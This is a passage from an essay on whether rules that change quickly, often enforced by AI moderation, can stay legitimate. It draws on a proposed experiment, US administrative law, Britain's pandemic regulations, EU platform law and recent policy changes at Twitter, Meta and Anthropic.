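Almost everyone in these experiments was a bystander. Pan and colleagues chose bystanders because most users never get into a dispute with moderators and an institution's legitimacy depends on what the wider public thinks. That is a sensible way to study public support for a platform, but we learn less from it about users whose own posts have just been removed.

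Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want a procedure for decisions affecting them personally and, separately, for the public. The answers did not seem to differ, which suggests that people apply the same standards to themselves as to others. But participants only imagined being refused. Someone whose account has disappeared has lost photographs, friends or income, and may have spent hours trying to find out why. Cai and colleagues note that many users complain of removals without a clear explanation and say they don't know what triggered them, whereas participants reading the vignettes had a full account of the case and the procedure.

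Two of the main findings might therefore change for people who have lost something. Agreement with the outcome could matter even more, since the loss is their own. Or the enforcer could matter more, because people who need to explain a misunderstanding want someone who can understand it and correct the mistake, while a bystander has nothing to explain. Platforms could test these possibilities by randomly sending half of a day's automated removals to a human for a second look, telling everyone affected truthfully who decided, and comparing the two groups' opinions a week later.

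### An experiment on speed and enforcer together

All of these experiments kept the rules fixed. Pan and colleagues varied who applied Facebook's standards but not the standards themselves, and the judges in the other studies applied settled law. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people object more to an AI enforcer when the rules keep changing.

An experiment could vary the two independently, along with notice. Researchers might run a small online forum for five days, where participants post picture captions and earn a little money for each one that stays up. The caption rule would have five versions. Half of the groups would get a different version each day, while each participant in the other half would keep one randomly chosen version for all five days. Both halves would then face the same mix of wordings, so any difference between them would come from the changes.

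A person would check the captions of half of each group, and an AI system would check the rest. The researchers would have to train the human checkers on each new version overnight. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of who enforces the rule with the effect of how well the enforcer knows it. Half of the participants would see the current rule before posting, and the rest would have to look it up. Before the week began, all participants would say which captions in a sample should stay up, giving a measure of agreement that later removals could not influence.

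At the end, participants would rate the forum's right to make and enforce its rules. Writing L for that rating, the researchers could estimate

L = b₀ + b₁R + b₂A + b₃N + b₄(R × A) + b₅(R × N) + cG

where R is 1 if the rule changes daily, A is 1 if an AI enforces it, N is 1 if participants get notice, and G is how far they agree with the decisions on their captions. The term b₄ shows whether the combination of speed and AI is worse than the two separately. Suppose, on a scale of 100, that people rate a stable rule with a human enforcer at 70, a changing rule with a human at 60, and a stable rule with an AI at 64. If the effects simply add up, a changing rule with an AI will score 54. If it scores 45 instead, b₄ is −9, and the pairing itself costs legitimacy.

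Defenders of stable rules should expect b₁ to be negative, and b₅ to be positive if knowing the rule is what matters. Those who think outcomes decide acceptance should expect c to be much larger than the other terms. The sign of b₄ is harder to guess. People may forgive frequent edits more easily when a machine applies each one to everybody at once, since a human team would apply them unevenly. They may also find it worse when a rule changes overnight and there is nobody to ask about it. Participants should be told at the start whether the rule might change, because the students whose experimenters broke a promise about voice reacted to the surprise.

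The experiment would need many more people than Pan and colleagues had. If ratings vary as much as they did in the bail study, researchers would need about 1,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. They would need about 4,400 to detect an interaction of the same size, because it compares two differences instead of two averages. They would probably also have to run the forum in many small groups and count participants who quit as carefully as those who stay.

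## What governments learned from making rules in a hurry

Nobody has tested whether a platform can change a rule quickly and keep it legitimate by consulting people afterwards. But governments have been rewriting rules in a hurry for a century, and the problems that courts and auditors have recorded help to answer the question. American law has let agencies change a rule first and consult people later, within limits, since 1946.

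### Rules that nobody could find

In the early 1930s the US government had no regular place to publish its rules. According to *Federal Register Act*, an overview of the law that fixed this, people found it extremely difficult, and sometimes impossible, to learn about rules that had legal force.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Panama Refining Co v. Ryan* (1935) is the notorious example. In July 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt banned the shipment between states of oil that producers had pumped beyond their state quotas. An industry code, which also had the force of law, made the pumping itself an offence. Texas oil companies challenged both in court. While the case was on its way to the Supreme Court, government lawyers discovered that an amendment in September 1933 had accidentally deleted the clause on pumping. For about a year, officials, companies and judges had argued over a rule that no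 longer existed. One of the companies' lawyers reportedly told the justices that the only copy of the code he had ever seen was in a government agent's hip pocket. The Court struck down the shipping ban on other grounds, because Congress had given the president the power to impose it without saying how to use that power.

In July 1935, Congress passed a law (Congress, 1935) that requires every agency to file its rules and the government printer to publish them "forthwith" in a new serial, the Federal Register. Under the law, an agency cannot enforce an unfiled rule against someone who didn't actually know about it.

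A platform's staff could repeat the Panama mistake by accidentally deleting a sentence while editing the prompt. Users might then keep obeying a published ban that the system no longer enforced, or lose posts that a published exception allowed. The log of prompt changes that Palla and colleagues propose would help staff catch the error. A further condition, based on the 1935 law, would be that nobody is penalized under wording that is not yet on file.

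### Asking first

Publication tells people what the rule is but gives them no say in it. Before 1946, agencies made much of their policy one case at a time, which left people unable to anticipate the next decision, according to the Fifth Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy* (2026). Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, considers them, and publishes the final rule, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. A later law extended the wait to 60 days for major rules, broadly those that affect the economy by $100 million a year or more.

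Congress also included a good cause exception, which lets agencies skip notice and comment when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it left all three terms undefined. The attorney general's 1947 manual on the Act gave the example of an aviation board that learns from a crash investigation that a safety rule must change without delay. Courts have called the exception "essentially an emergency procedure", according to *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026). But the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* notes that judges disagree about which facts justify the exception and how closely to check an agency's claim.

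Agencies have built two shortened procedures on this exception, and sometimes they skip comment altogether.

| Procedure | When the rule takes effect | When the public comments |
|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment | Normally 30 days or more after the final version appears | Before the agency decides |
| Interim final rule | Usually at once | Afterwards, and the agency may revise the rule in a second, final version |
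| Direct final rule | On a stated date, unless someone objects | Between publication and that date |
| Final rule without comment | Usually at once | Never |

The interim final rule is the closest thing in government to changing a rule overnight and taking comments afterward. The Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that such a rule can satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 if the agency publishes everything a proposal would have contained and then answers the comments in a final version.

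The direct final rule works like unanimous consent. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started to use it for routine approvals that attracted no comments, and it withdrew a rule if even one person objected. After about ten years it reported that nobody had ever challenged one in court. The Department of Energy used the method for a more contested rule. In 2023 it proposed efficiency standards for stoves by the ordinary route and received many objections. In February 2024 it issued many of the same requirements as a direct final rule, relying on a joint statement from manufacturers and environmental groups and on a statute that lets it weigh objections instead of withdrawing at the first one. Two groups of states objected on the last day for comments, and the department decided that their objections gave no reason to withdraw the rule. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals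 court, upheld the states' challenge in August 2026. Its opinion is openly hostile to the stove rules, which it says make appliances "more expensive and less useful", but the procedural complaint doesn't depend on that, because an agency can hardly claim consensus when it already knows people object.

A platform could apply the one-objection test to a smaller body, such as a panel of 30 users who can each send an edit back for fuller discussion. The test would not work across all users, because among millions someone will object to anything.

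Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined four decades of federal rules in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found little sign that the ordinary procedure had stopped agencies from issuing many rules or from finishing most of them in reasonable time. Critics use "ossification" to mean that the procedure has made rulemaking far too slow, because agencies write enormous justifications to protect themselves in court. Complex rules do take months and sometimes years. Agencies also have ways around the procedure and often use them.

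### How often agencies skip it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has counted three times how many rules were issued without a proposal. GAO's first *Federal Rulemaking* report, from 1998, found that about half of the 4,658 final actions published in 1997 had no proposal. Most of these concerned administrative or technical matters of limited reach, but 11 of the 61 major rules also lacked a proposal. GAO (2012) found that about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules had no proposal from 2003 to 2010.

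GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found 128 such rules among 1,177 major ones between January 2013 and January 2025, or 11%. The two percentages are not comparable, despite the apparent steep fall, because this time GAO counted only rules that agencies had labelled interim final or direct final. The interim final rules are more interesting because they show what happens when an agency promises to consider public comments after issuing a rule.

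Agencies issued 116 of these interim rules. They cited good cause for 82, usually saying that delay would harm the public. They asked for comments on 115 and received some on 109, in one case more than 120,000. But they followed only 52 with a final version, and in 49 of those they recorded that they had considered the comments. The rules were already in force when people commented, and for 60 of the 109 that drew comments (55%), no final rule shows that the agency considered them. Agencies are not always obliged to answer, and some of the comments may have been trivial. An older count of interim rules since the early 1990s, which Hart-Curran and Kranz cite, also found that about 60% never got a final version.

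Federal agencies that put a rule into force and promise to reconsider it often never do, probably because they already have the rule they wanted and their staff have other work. When comments come first, an agency has to deal with them to get its rule. A platform would be under the same pressure. Facebook made 110 of the changes that Decode Democracy counted over about a year and a half. If it had put each into force at once with a promise to reconsider, and had kept that promise as often as federal agencies do, it would never have returned to about 60 of them.

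Most of the rushed rules came during the pandemic. Agencies issued between three and ten major interim or direct final rules a year before 2020, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, and returned to roughly the old number from 2023. Agencies also explained their rules less well during the emergency. Only a third of the 55 pandemic rules gave any information on expected costs and benefits, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before and after it. Thirty of the 55 set up loans for small businesses that needed the money within weeks, and Congress had told the agency issuing them to skip the usual steps, so few people would say it should have waited.

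### Changing a policy with reasons

An agency must repeal a rule through the same procedure it used to make the rule. Courts have added requirements for agencies that change their position, even when they don't need to hold a comment period.

For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, did not treat a single passing swear word on live television as indecent. It changed this policy in a 2004 case, then applied the new one to remarks made at two awards shows in 2002 and 2003. Fox, which had broadcast both shows, argued that the change was arbitrary. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009) the Supreme Court sided with the agency, five votes to four. An agency must show that it knows it is changing course and must have good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. If the new policy contradicts facts it found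 earlier, or if people have relied heavily on the old one, the agency must give a fuller explanation.

Under this test, an agency may change its policy any number of times, but officials may not start enforcing a different policy while pretending that nothing has changed. A platform would do badly on the test if it replaced its model and told users that the rules were the same when many borderline posts now got a different verdict.

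The dispute returned to the Court in 2012, and this time Fox won. The Court held that the FCC had not given broadcasters fair notice that passing expletives could count as indecent before the programmes aired. It also threw out a fine of about $1.24 million against ABC stations for brief nudity in a 2003 drama. The agency could keep its new policy but could not punish broadcasters for what they had aired under the old one. By the same principle, a platform could ban the nickname within a morning but could not punish someone for a joke posted at nine o'clock, before the ban.

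*DHS v. Regents* (2020) also addressed reliance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security began to protect from deportation people who had come to the United States illegally as children, and to let them work. About 700,000 people were in the programme when the department ended it in 2017, after the attorney general advised that it was unlawful. The Supreme Court ruled, again five to four, that the department could end the programme but had not considered the decision properly. The department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the rest, or asked what people had done in reliance on the programme, such as starting degrees, taking jobs and buying homes. It could have concluded that other interests mattered more, but it had to consider people's reliance and explain its conclusion.

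The Court also refused to rely on a fuller set of reasons that a new secretary had written nine months after the decision, because only the reasons the agency had acted on counted. The same standard is useful for removal notices written by a language model.

In the case of the film-maker with the war documentary, a platform that followed *Regents* could still tighten its rule on violent footage next week. But its staff would have to ask who had already spent months on work under the old rule, and consider a grace period or an exemption before rejecting either. A policy team could do this in an afternoon and write down the answer.

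Courts still enforce this requirement. In June 2026 a federal judge in Washington vacated a tax notice that limited how wind and solar projects qualify for credits, because the government had not weighed developers' reliance or explained the change well enough, according to Law360's *DC Judge Undoes IRS Wind, Solar Tax Credit Limitations*.

### Repeals without notice since 2025

The second Trump administration has tried to make repeal much quicker. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, an April 2025 memorandum, told agencies to check their rules against ten Supreme Court decisions and, where the good cause exception allowed, to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without notice and comment. It argued that keeping an unlawful rule in force is clearly contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

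This argument is reasonable when a court has struck down the rule, because comments could not change the outcome. Hart-Curran and Kranz, critics of the policy at a Harvard environmental law programme, object that the memorandum lets an agency decide for itself that its rule is unlawful. An agency with a new reading of a statute usually still has choices, such as repealing only half the rule, and comments might help it choose. Few agencies have relied on the memorandum's theory.

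Agencies have also taken other shortcuts. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a rule on water flow from shower heads a week after the president ordered it to, and gave the order as its only reason. The Department of Health and Human Services dropped its 1971 policy of inviting comments even where the law didn't require them, saying that the extra steps cost money and kept it from adapting quickly. These two changes are little evidence of whether agencies skip notice more often overall. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 were issued without notice and comment, which is no higher than GAO's older figures. But the kind of rule issued without notice has changed. Older ones were mostly technical or urgent, while several recent ones reversed contested policies.

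EPA's handling of emission limits for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, shows what can happen when an agency makes rules without outside comment. In July 2025 the agency delayed the limits by interim final rule, saying plants could not meet them in time. That autumn it withdrew the delay because it no longer believed plants faced serious immediate difficulty. In November the president exempted every plant for two years, saying the timetable was impossible. Hart-Curran and Kranz think an ordinary comment period might have produced one carefully considered decision, but the last reversal seems to come more from a disagreement between the agency and the White House than from a shortage of information.

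Courts have rejected some of these moves. A judge in Washington vacated parts of a February 2026 rule under which many people appealing against deportation would have lost automatically, because the government had wrongly called it a matter of internal procedure. The government has appealed. Another judge struck down a $100,000 fee on visa applications for skilled workers, partly for lack of notice and comment. A different federal court had upheld the fee (The Regulatory Review, 2026). EPA asked judges to cancel its own limit on fine soot, which would have spared it a rulemaking, but they refused and upheld the limit (Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

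Courts can do much less about a rule once it has served its purpose. On 3 July 2025 EPA extended several deadlines for steel mills by interim final rule, and environmental groups sued within the month. On 3 December EPA took account of public comments and replaced it with a final rule. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026), the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, dismissed the case against the interim rule. Even if EPA had lacked good cause, the judges wrote, "we could provide no meaningful relief for that alleged defect". The interim rule had been in force for 153 days, and no court decided whether it was lawful.

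Later public comments can repair a rule's legal defects without giving any remedy to the people it affected in the meantime. On a platform, a bad rule may be in force for only four hours, which is too short for anyone to appeal. Even after the platform corrects the rule, the posts removed under it stay down unless someone restores them.

### AI as drafter and reader

Agencies have also started to use AI to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to do so, and that Daniel Cohen, a lawyer there, had told colleagues the tools would help them work "better and faster". The department's general counsel wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Google's Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He told staff that the rules did not have to be perfect or even very good, only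 "good enough". At a demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. Staff worried about errors in rules that keep aircraft and gas pipelines safe.

Other agencies have taken similar steps. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, and a proposal by DOGE, the cost-cutting team, to rescind half of all federal regulations with the help of a language model. The housing department and the federal consumer finance regulator have used a tool called SweetREX in decisions about regulations. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, warns that private contractors build many such systems, and that government purchasing rules emphasize openness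 much less than rulemaking law does.

Faster drafting makes the comment period a larger share of the time it takes to make a rule. Suppose a rule takes 12 months to draft, two months for comments, six months to answer them and two months of waiting before it takes effect. The comment and waiting periods make up four of the 22 months, or 18%. If AI cuts drafting and answering to a month each, those four months become two-thirds of a six-month process. Officials in a hurry will then see consultation as the main obstacle rather than one delay among several. Platforms reached this point first, when they no longer had to retrain a classifier each time they edited a rule.

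Nobody outside an agency can tell which rules AI helped to write. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in a forthcoming article that this defeats any legal challenge to improper use, because challengers must first know that AI was used (Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026)). Judges generally presume that officials have done their jobs properly, which Dooling thinks was tolerable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. Ascher points out in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that the 1946 Act already requires agencies to reveal the important data behind a proposal and the assumptions of any computer model they use. People can therefore ask in their comments whether an agency used AI, with which prompts, and what staff did with the output,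 and the agency probably has to give a reasoned reply. Ascher concedes that the law may not require disclosure of every use.

AI could also help agencies keep their promises to listen. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, though former officials warn that courts may overturn decisions that rest on such tools. Nobody reads 120,000 comments closely, but if a model sorted them well, an agency would have less excuse for leaving an interim rule unfinished for years. However, Esaiasson and colleagues found that it is hard to convince people who dislike a decision that anyone listened to them, and telling them that software read their comments probably won't help.

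### Software that rewrote the law by accident

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes software that changed the law without anyone deciding to. From 2004 Colorado used a new computer system to decide who qualified for food assistance, medical cover and other benefits. Programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into it over the next few years as they turned statutes and regulations into code. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Some patients with breast or cervical cancer lost medical cover because the code applied income limits that the law did not contain.

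Citron argued that these were effectively new rules. They applied to everyone in the same position and determined what people received, yet no one had published them or invited comments. The caseworkers who might have caught the mistakes had come to rely on the software's output. Citron proposed that agencies test such systems thoroughly, open the code to inspection, record which rules produced each decision, and automate only policies that had been through proper rulemaking.

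When a model reads the policy text, no programmer has to translate it into code, the step that introduced Colorado's errors. But a platform's staff often rewrite the policy to suit the model, and they can drop a condition as easily as a programmer can. Colorado's errors also lasted because each claimant saw only one refusal, just as a user who loses a post sees only that removal.

### Britain's pandemic regulations

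If hurried rules reduce public support for an authority, the effect should be clearest in the pandemic, when governments changed the rules of daily life every few weeks. England is a good case because its ministers could make laws within hours.

On the evening of 23 March 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told people to stay at home. The regulations that turned this into law in England took effect as soon as they were made, at 1 p.m. on 26 March, so for almost three days the police had no power to enforce an instruction that most people took for law. The regulations went before Parliament at 2.30 p.m., after MPs had left for Easter. The House of Commons debated them on 4 May, 39 days after they took effect, and by then ministers had already amended them. All of this was lawful, because a 1984 public health act lets ministers make urgent regulations that lapse after 28 days, not counting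 breaks in the parliamentary calendar, unless both Houses approve them.

Later changes were sometimes just as sudden. The "rule of six", which limited the size of gatherings, came into force at midnight on 13 September 2020, less than an hour after the government published the text. In *Emergency State* (2022), the barrister Adam Wagner counted more than 100 lockdown laws, or about one a week for a little over two years. At the end of September 2020, the Speaker of the Commons publicly rebuked ministers for publishing important rules only hours before they took effect, and the government promised to seek votes in advance on major national measures where it could. It did so for the second lockdown. Johnson announced it on 31 October, MPs approved it by 516 votes to 38 on 4 November, and it began the next day. Five days was enough to publish the rules, debate them and vote, so ministers had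 an option between months of procedure and none.

The people who enforced the rules struggled with them, as human reviewers do when a platform changes its rules. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 231 charges and found that all 44 under the new Coronavirus Act were wrong, as were 12 of the 187 under the lockdown regulations.

Complexity probably damaged public understanding of COVID-19 rules more than haste did. University College London's COVID-19 Social Study surveyed more than 70,000 people during the pandemic. During the strict lockdown, about 90% said they broadly understood the rules, even though the rules had come in overnight. "Stay at home" was new but simple. By July 2020, as restrictions eased and the rules filled with exceptions, the figure was about 45% in England, 61% in Wales and 75% in Scotland. Scotland's government had also changed its rules repeatedly by then,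 in published phases, yet far more people there than in England said they understood them. The comparison is imperfect because England was easing its restrictions faster, and the survey measured how well people thought they understood the rules, not whether they were right.

Frequent change may still have done harm of its own. In focus groups that Simon Williams and colleagues ran in Britain, participants described "alert fatigue", meaning that they had stopped paying attention to news of the rules because the rules kept changing. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) used survey data from 14 countries to test for a different kind of fatigue, weariness with the restrictions themselves. They found that people gradually kept less distance from each other but wore masks more as the year went on. General weariness with the rules would have reduced both. People seem to have dropped what was burdensome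 and kept what had become a habit, even though most of them had started wearing masks only months before and Aristotle thought such habits took a long time to form.

Trust fell most visibly when the rules had not changed. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles from London to Durham during the lockdown, and Johnson declined to dismiss him. People complained that the rules were not applied equally to everyone. Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright, who worked on the London study, found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic then dropped in England, but confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments did not fall in the same way. The same researchers later followed 51,600 adults and found that people whose confidence in the government rose also reported following the rules more closely. Some other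 change, such as in the number of deaths, could have caused both.

The British record therefore supports the case for stable rules less than its defenders might expect. People understood and obeyed a drastic rule made without any procedure, when they were frightened and agreed with it. They lost track when the rules became complicated, and lost confidence when the authorities seemed to exempt one of their own. A platform that bans a slur is not acting in an emergency, so it should expect less patience than Johnson's government received in the first weeks of lockdown.

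### Whether the public minds how a rule was adopted

Some American experiments have varied how the government adopts a policy, which the pandemic surveys didn't do. In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), the political scientists Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski described policies to national samples and varied whether the president achieved them through legislation or by acting alone. People judged the president more harshly when he acted alone, and the difference was largest among those who supported the policy. Opponents may already have thought too poorly of him for the method to make much difference.

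Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017). In their experiments, people's views of unilateral action depended mostly on their party and whether they liked the policy, and constitutional concerns mattered little. This matches the Swedish finding that outcomes matter far more than procedure. The two studies are compatible if the procedural penalty is real but small. Neither is about comment periods or publication, though. People are much more familiar with presidents bypassing Congress than with agencies citing good cause, and few could say whether an agency had consulted anyone about the rule on shower heads.

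A platform that skips consultation on any one rule change, then, will probably lose little public support. Procedure matters more to the few people who try to use it, and to the quality of the resulting rules.

### What carries over to private platforms

Platforms can easily adopt several of these remedies. A platform can publish each version of a rule before enforcing it, say when it has changed its position, and consider who relied on the old wording. It can also keep a version of the good cause exception, so that it can remove a false message about an earthquake shelter at once but wait a week before changing its rule on satire. Staff who claim an emergency would have to write down why.

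American agencies that could leave interim rules in place mostly did, which strengthens the case for emergency bans that expire by default, as British health regulations do. The nickname ban, for example, could lapse after 28 days unless people outside the team that wrote it had read the objections and renewed it. If the reviewers were late, members of the religious group would face the insults again. The platform could reduce that risk by sending reminders or allowing one short extension, but without some deadline, nothing would force it to keep its promise to reconsider the ban.

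Other safeguards depend on institutions that platforms lack. Voters who disliked the lockdowns could eventually remove the government that imposed them, and a British minister who published rules at midnight had to face MPs. Users don't elect the people who run a platform, but they can leave it more easily than most citizens can leave a country, which is a reason to hold a forum to a lower standard than a state. That reason is weaker when the user is a seller or performer whose customers are all on one platform.

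The larger loss is independent review by courts. The broadcasters got their fines cancelled and the programme for child migrants survived because judges independent of the agencies could overrule them. Under American law, a company generally owes its users what its terms of service promise, and those terms usually let it change the rules whenever it likes. A user can complain, but the company then judges its own change. Private companies also generally don't have to give reasons, although European Union law now requires platforms to give some. Giving reasons voluntarily is worthwhile, but the reasons in *Fox* and *Regents* mattered because a court was going to test them. In *Regents* the court found them inadequate, and the government had to leave the programme in place.

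## Notice, explanation and appeal on platforms

On the procedural view, people will accept a rule changed overnight if the platform tells them about it, explains its decisions and hears their objections. In most of the world, companies choose whether to do any of this. The European Union requires some of these steps, but most of its requirements still allow a platform to change a rule and enforce it within the hour.

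### What European law requires

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to online services with users in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 14(2) requires a company to inform users of any significant change to its terms, but it sets no notice period, and the Act doesn't define "significant". Based on the preamble, the law firm Freshfields interprets the word as covering changes that could materially alter users' rights and obligations or affect their use of the service. A platform could argue that its existing ban on slurs already covered the nickname, so the eleven o'clock edit wasn't significant and needed no announcement. It could argue the same about an edit to a prompt that users never see.

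Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company to send the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the day it removes a post, makes it harder to find, stops payments or suspends an account. The statement must name the rule, explain why the post broke it, disclose any use of automation and describe how to challenge the decision. Article 17 does not expressly require the company to mention that the rule is newer than the post.

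Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge under Article 20. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not leave them to software alone (Article 20(6)). Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide and cannot force the platform to comply. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21. Article 15 requires most companies to publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. Outsiders need the reversal figure to judge whether appeals restrain a platform or merely placate users. The Act is listed as in force (EUR-Lex, 2026).

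People who sell to consumers through a platform have stronger rights under the EU's 2019 platform-to-business Regulation. Article 3(2) gives them at least 15 days' notice of any change to the terms, and longer if they need time to adapt. Article 3(3) makes changes without that notice void. The definition of "terms" covers anything the platform sets by itself to govern its relationship with sellers, whatever its name or form, so a list of banned words might well count.

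A seller who lists a new product during the 15-day notice period normally counts as having waived the rest of it, so a busy shop might get only one day's notice.

| Duty | Protects | A rule edited at eleven and enforced at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users of significant changes (Digital Services Act, Art. 14(2)) | All users | Probably complies if the platform announces the change at all |
| Give reasons for a removal (Art. 17) | All users | Complies if the notice goes out the same day |
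| Keep people involved in complaints (Art. 20(6)) | All users | Complies, because the review comes afterwards |
| Give 15 days' notice (platform-to-business Regulation, Art. 3(2)) | Business users | Breaks the duty, unless an exception applies |
| Make no retroactive changes (Art. 8(a)) | Business users | Arguably breaks the duty if the listing is older than the edit |

The exceptions in Article 3(4) cover legal obligations and unforeseen, imminent dangers such as fraud, malware, spam and data breaches, but they do not mention new slurs. On the last duty, a platform might reply that it applied the new wording only to content still displayed after eleven.

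The EU may lose its clearest rule against changing a seller's terms overnight. The Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would repeal the Regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The repeal was still in the title of a May 2026 compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and next have to negotiate with the Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that another major EU law, the Digital Markets Act, borrows definitions from the Regulation, so legislators would have to rework that too.

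### How platforms announce changes

Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) examines 14 policy changes on YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in the United States, most from the second half of 2025. It compares the date of each change with the date the company announced it, and notes whether the company used a press release, an email, an in-app message or only the policy page.

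Seven of the 14 changes came with no advance notice. The other seven came with 13, 15, 24, 30, 36, 45 and 70 days' notice. Companies gave the longest notice for changes to privacy policies and terms of service, such as Facebook's decision to use people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements. Three of the four changes to community guidelines, the rules that moderation systems enforce, had no notice. In those three, Facebook began removing accounts for interacting with content that broke its rules, LinkedIn banned political advertisements, and YouTube took colloidal silver, a quack remedy, off its list of harmful substances. TikTok announced the fourth change, its new guidelines, 30 days ahead.

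These figures can't be read as a rate, because the researchers picked examples that differed in how companies announced them and relied on press reports and user forums to find out who had received a message. The contrast between privacy policies and community guidelines is still suggestive. Privacy regulators take an interest in how companies announce changes to privacy policies, but nobody in the United States does the same for community guidelines.

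Advance notice did not always protect past work. In July 2025 YouTube gave 13 days' notice that it would rename its policy denying advertising money to "repetitious" videos and apply it to "inauthentic" ones. Creators had until the new wording took effect to delete videos that didn't comply, and YouTube published its clarifications only four days before then. Someone with ten years of videos would have had little time to work out which were at risk.

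### Changes at Twitter, Meta and Anthropic

On 14 December 2022, Twitter suspended an account that tracked Elon Musk's private jet and, the same day, banned sharing other people's live locations. Musk, who had bought the company that October, had promised a few weeks earlier to leave the account alone. The next day Twitter suspended several journalists who had covered the dispute. Ella Irwin, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, told Reuters that staff had manually reviewed accounts that linked to the jet tracker.

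On 18 December Twitter banned users from promoting rival networks, including links to their own profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Mastodon. Its software had already been blocking many Mastodon links as "potentially harmful" for several days, so part of the ban was enforced before it was written. After a day of protest, Twitter withdrew the policy, and Musk apologised and promised that users would vote on major changes in future. Defenders of fast revision cite quick reversal as a benefit, and Twitter did reverse this rule quickly, but it did so because of a public outcry. A clumsy rule that affected only a few obscure accounts would probably have lasted longer.

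Meta also changed its rules suddenly on 7 January 2025, when it announced the end of professional fact-checking in the United States and loosened its policy on hate speech. It said it would focus automatic detection on illegal content and the most serious violations, and wait for users to report lesser ones. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions, took up the changes that April. According to the Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, Meta announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and published nothing about whether it had first studied their effect on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess the effects on immigrants and LGBTQIA+ people, among others. People in these groups may have relied on the old protections, and would have had no chance to object before losing them.

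In the same set of decisions, the Board also criticised Meta for acting too slowly. During the British riots of summer 2024, Meta classed the United Kingdom as a high-risk location on 6 August, after users had posted three messages that called for violence against immigrants and Muslims. Both criticisms are fair, because Meta rushed a change that could have waited, and it delayed an emergency measure.

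Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, gave users much more notice, at 35 days. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, to take effect on 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The rule applies only in extreme cases and leaves out ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Since 2025, Anthropic has let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, so AI already polices some of this conduct. It is less clear who decides on heavier penalties. Because the rule is worded as a standard, enforcement could also become stricter without any change to the text.

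The pace of these changes had little to do with AI. Staff enforced Twitter's abrupt ban on live locations, Meta relied less on automation as it rushed out its new policy, and Anthropic, an AI company, gave the longest notice.

### Meta's mistakes in 2026

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta told them it would delete their accounts for breaking its rules on fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells the case from a New York Times investigation. Hackers took over the accounts of another user, who runs a group celebrating Juneteenth. She then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material and got them back only when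 the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

Meta again cited its 13% lower error rate and said that its new AI tools also catch 10% more violations than human reviewers. It added that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. If so, these cases are not evidence against language models, but they still show that appeals failed to correct mistaken bans.

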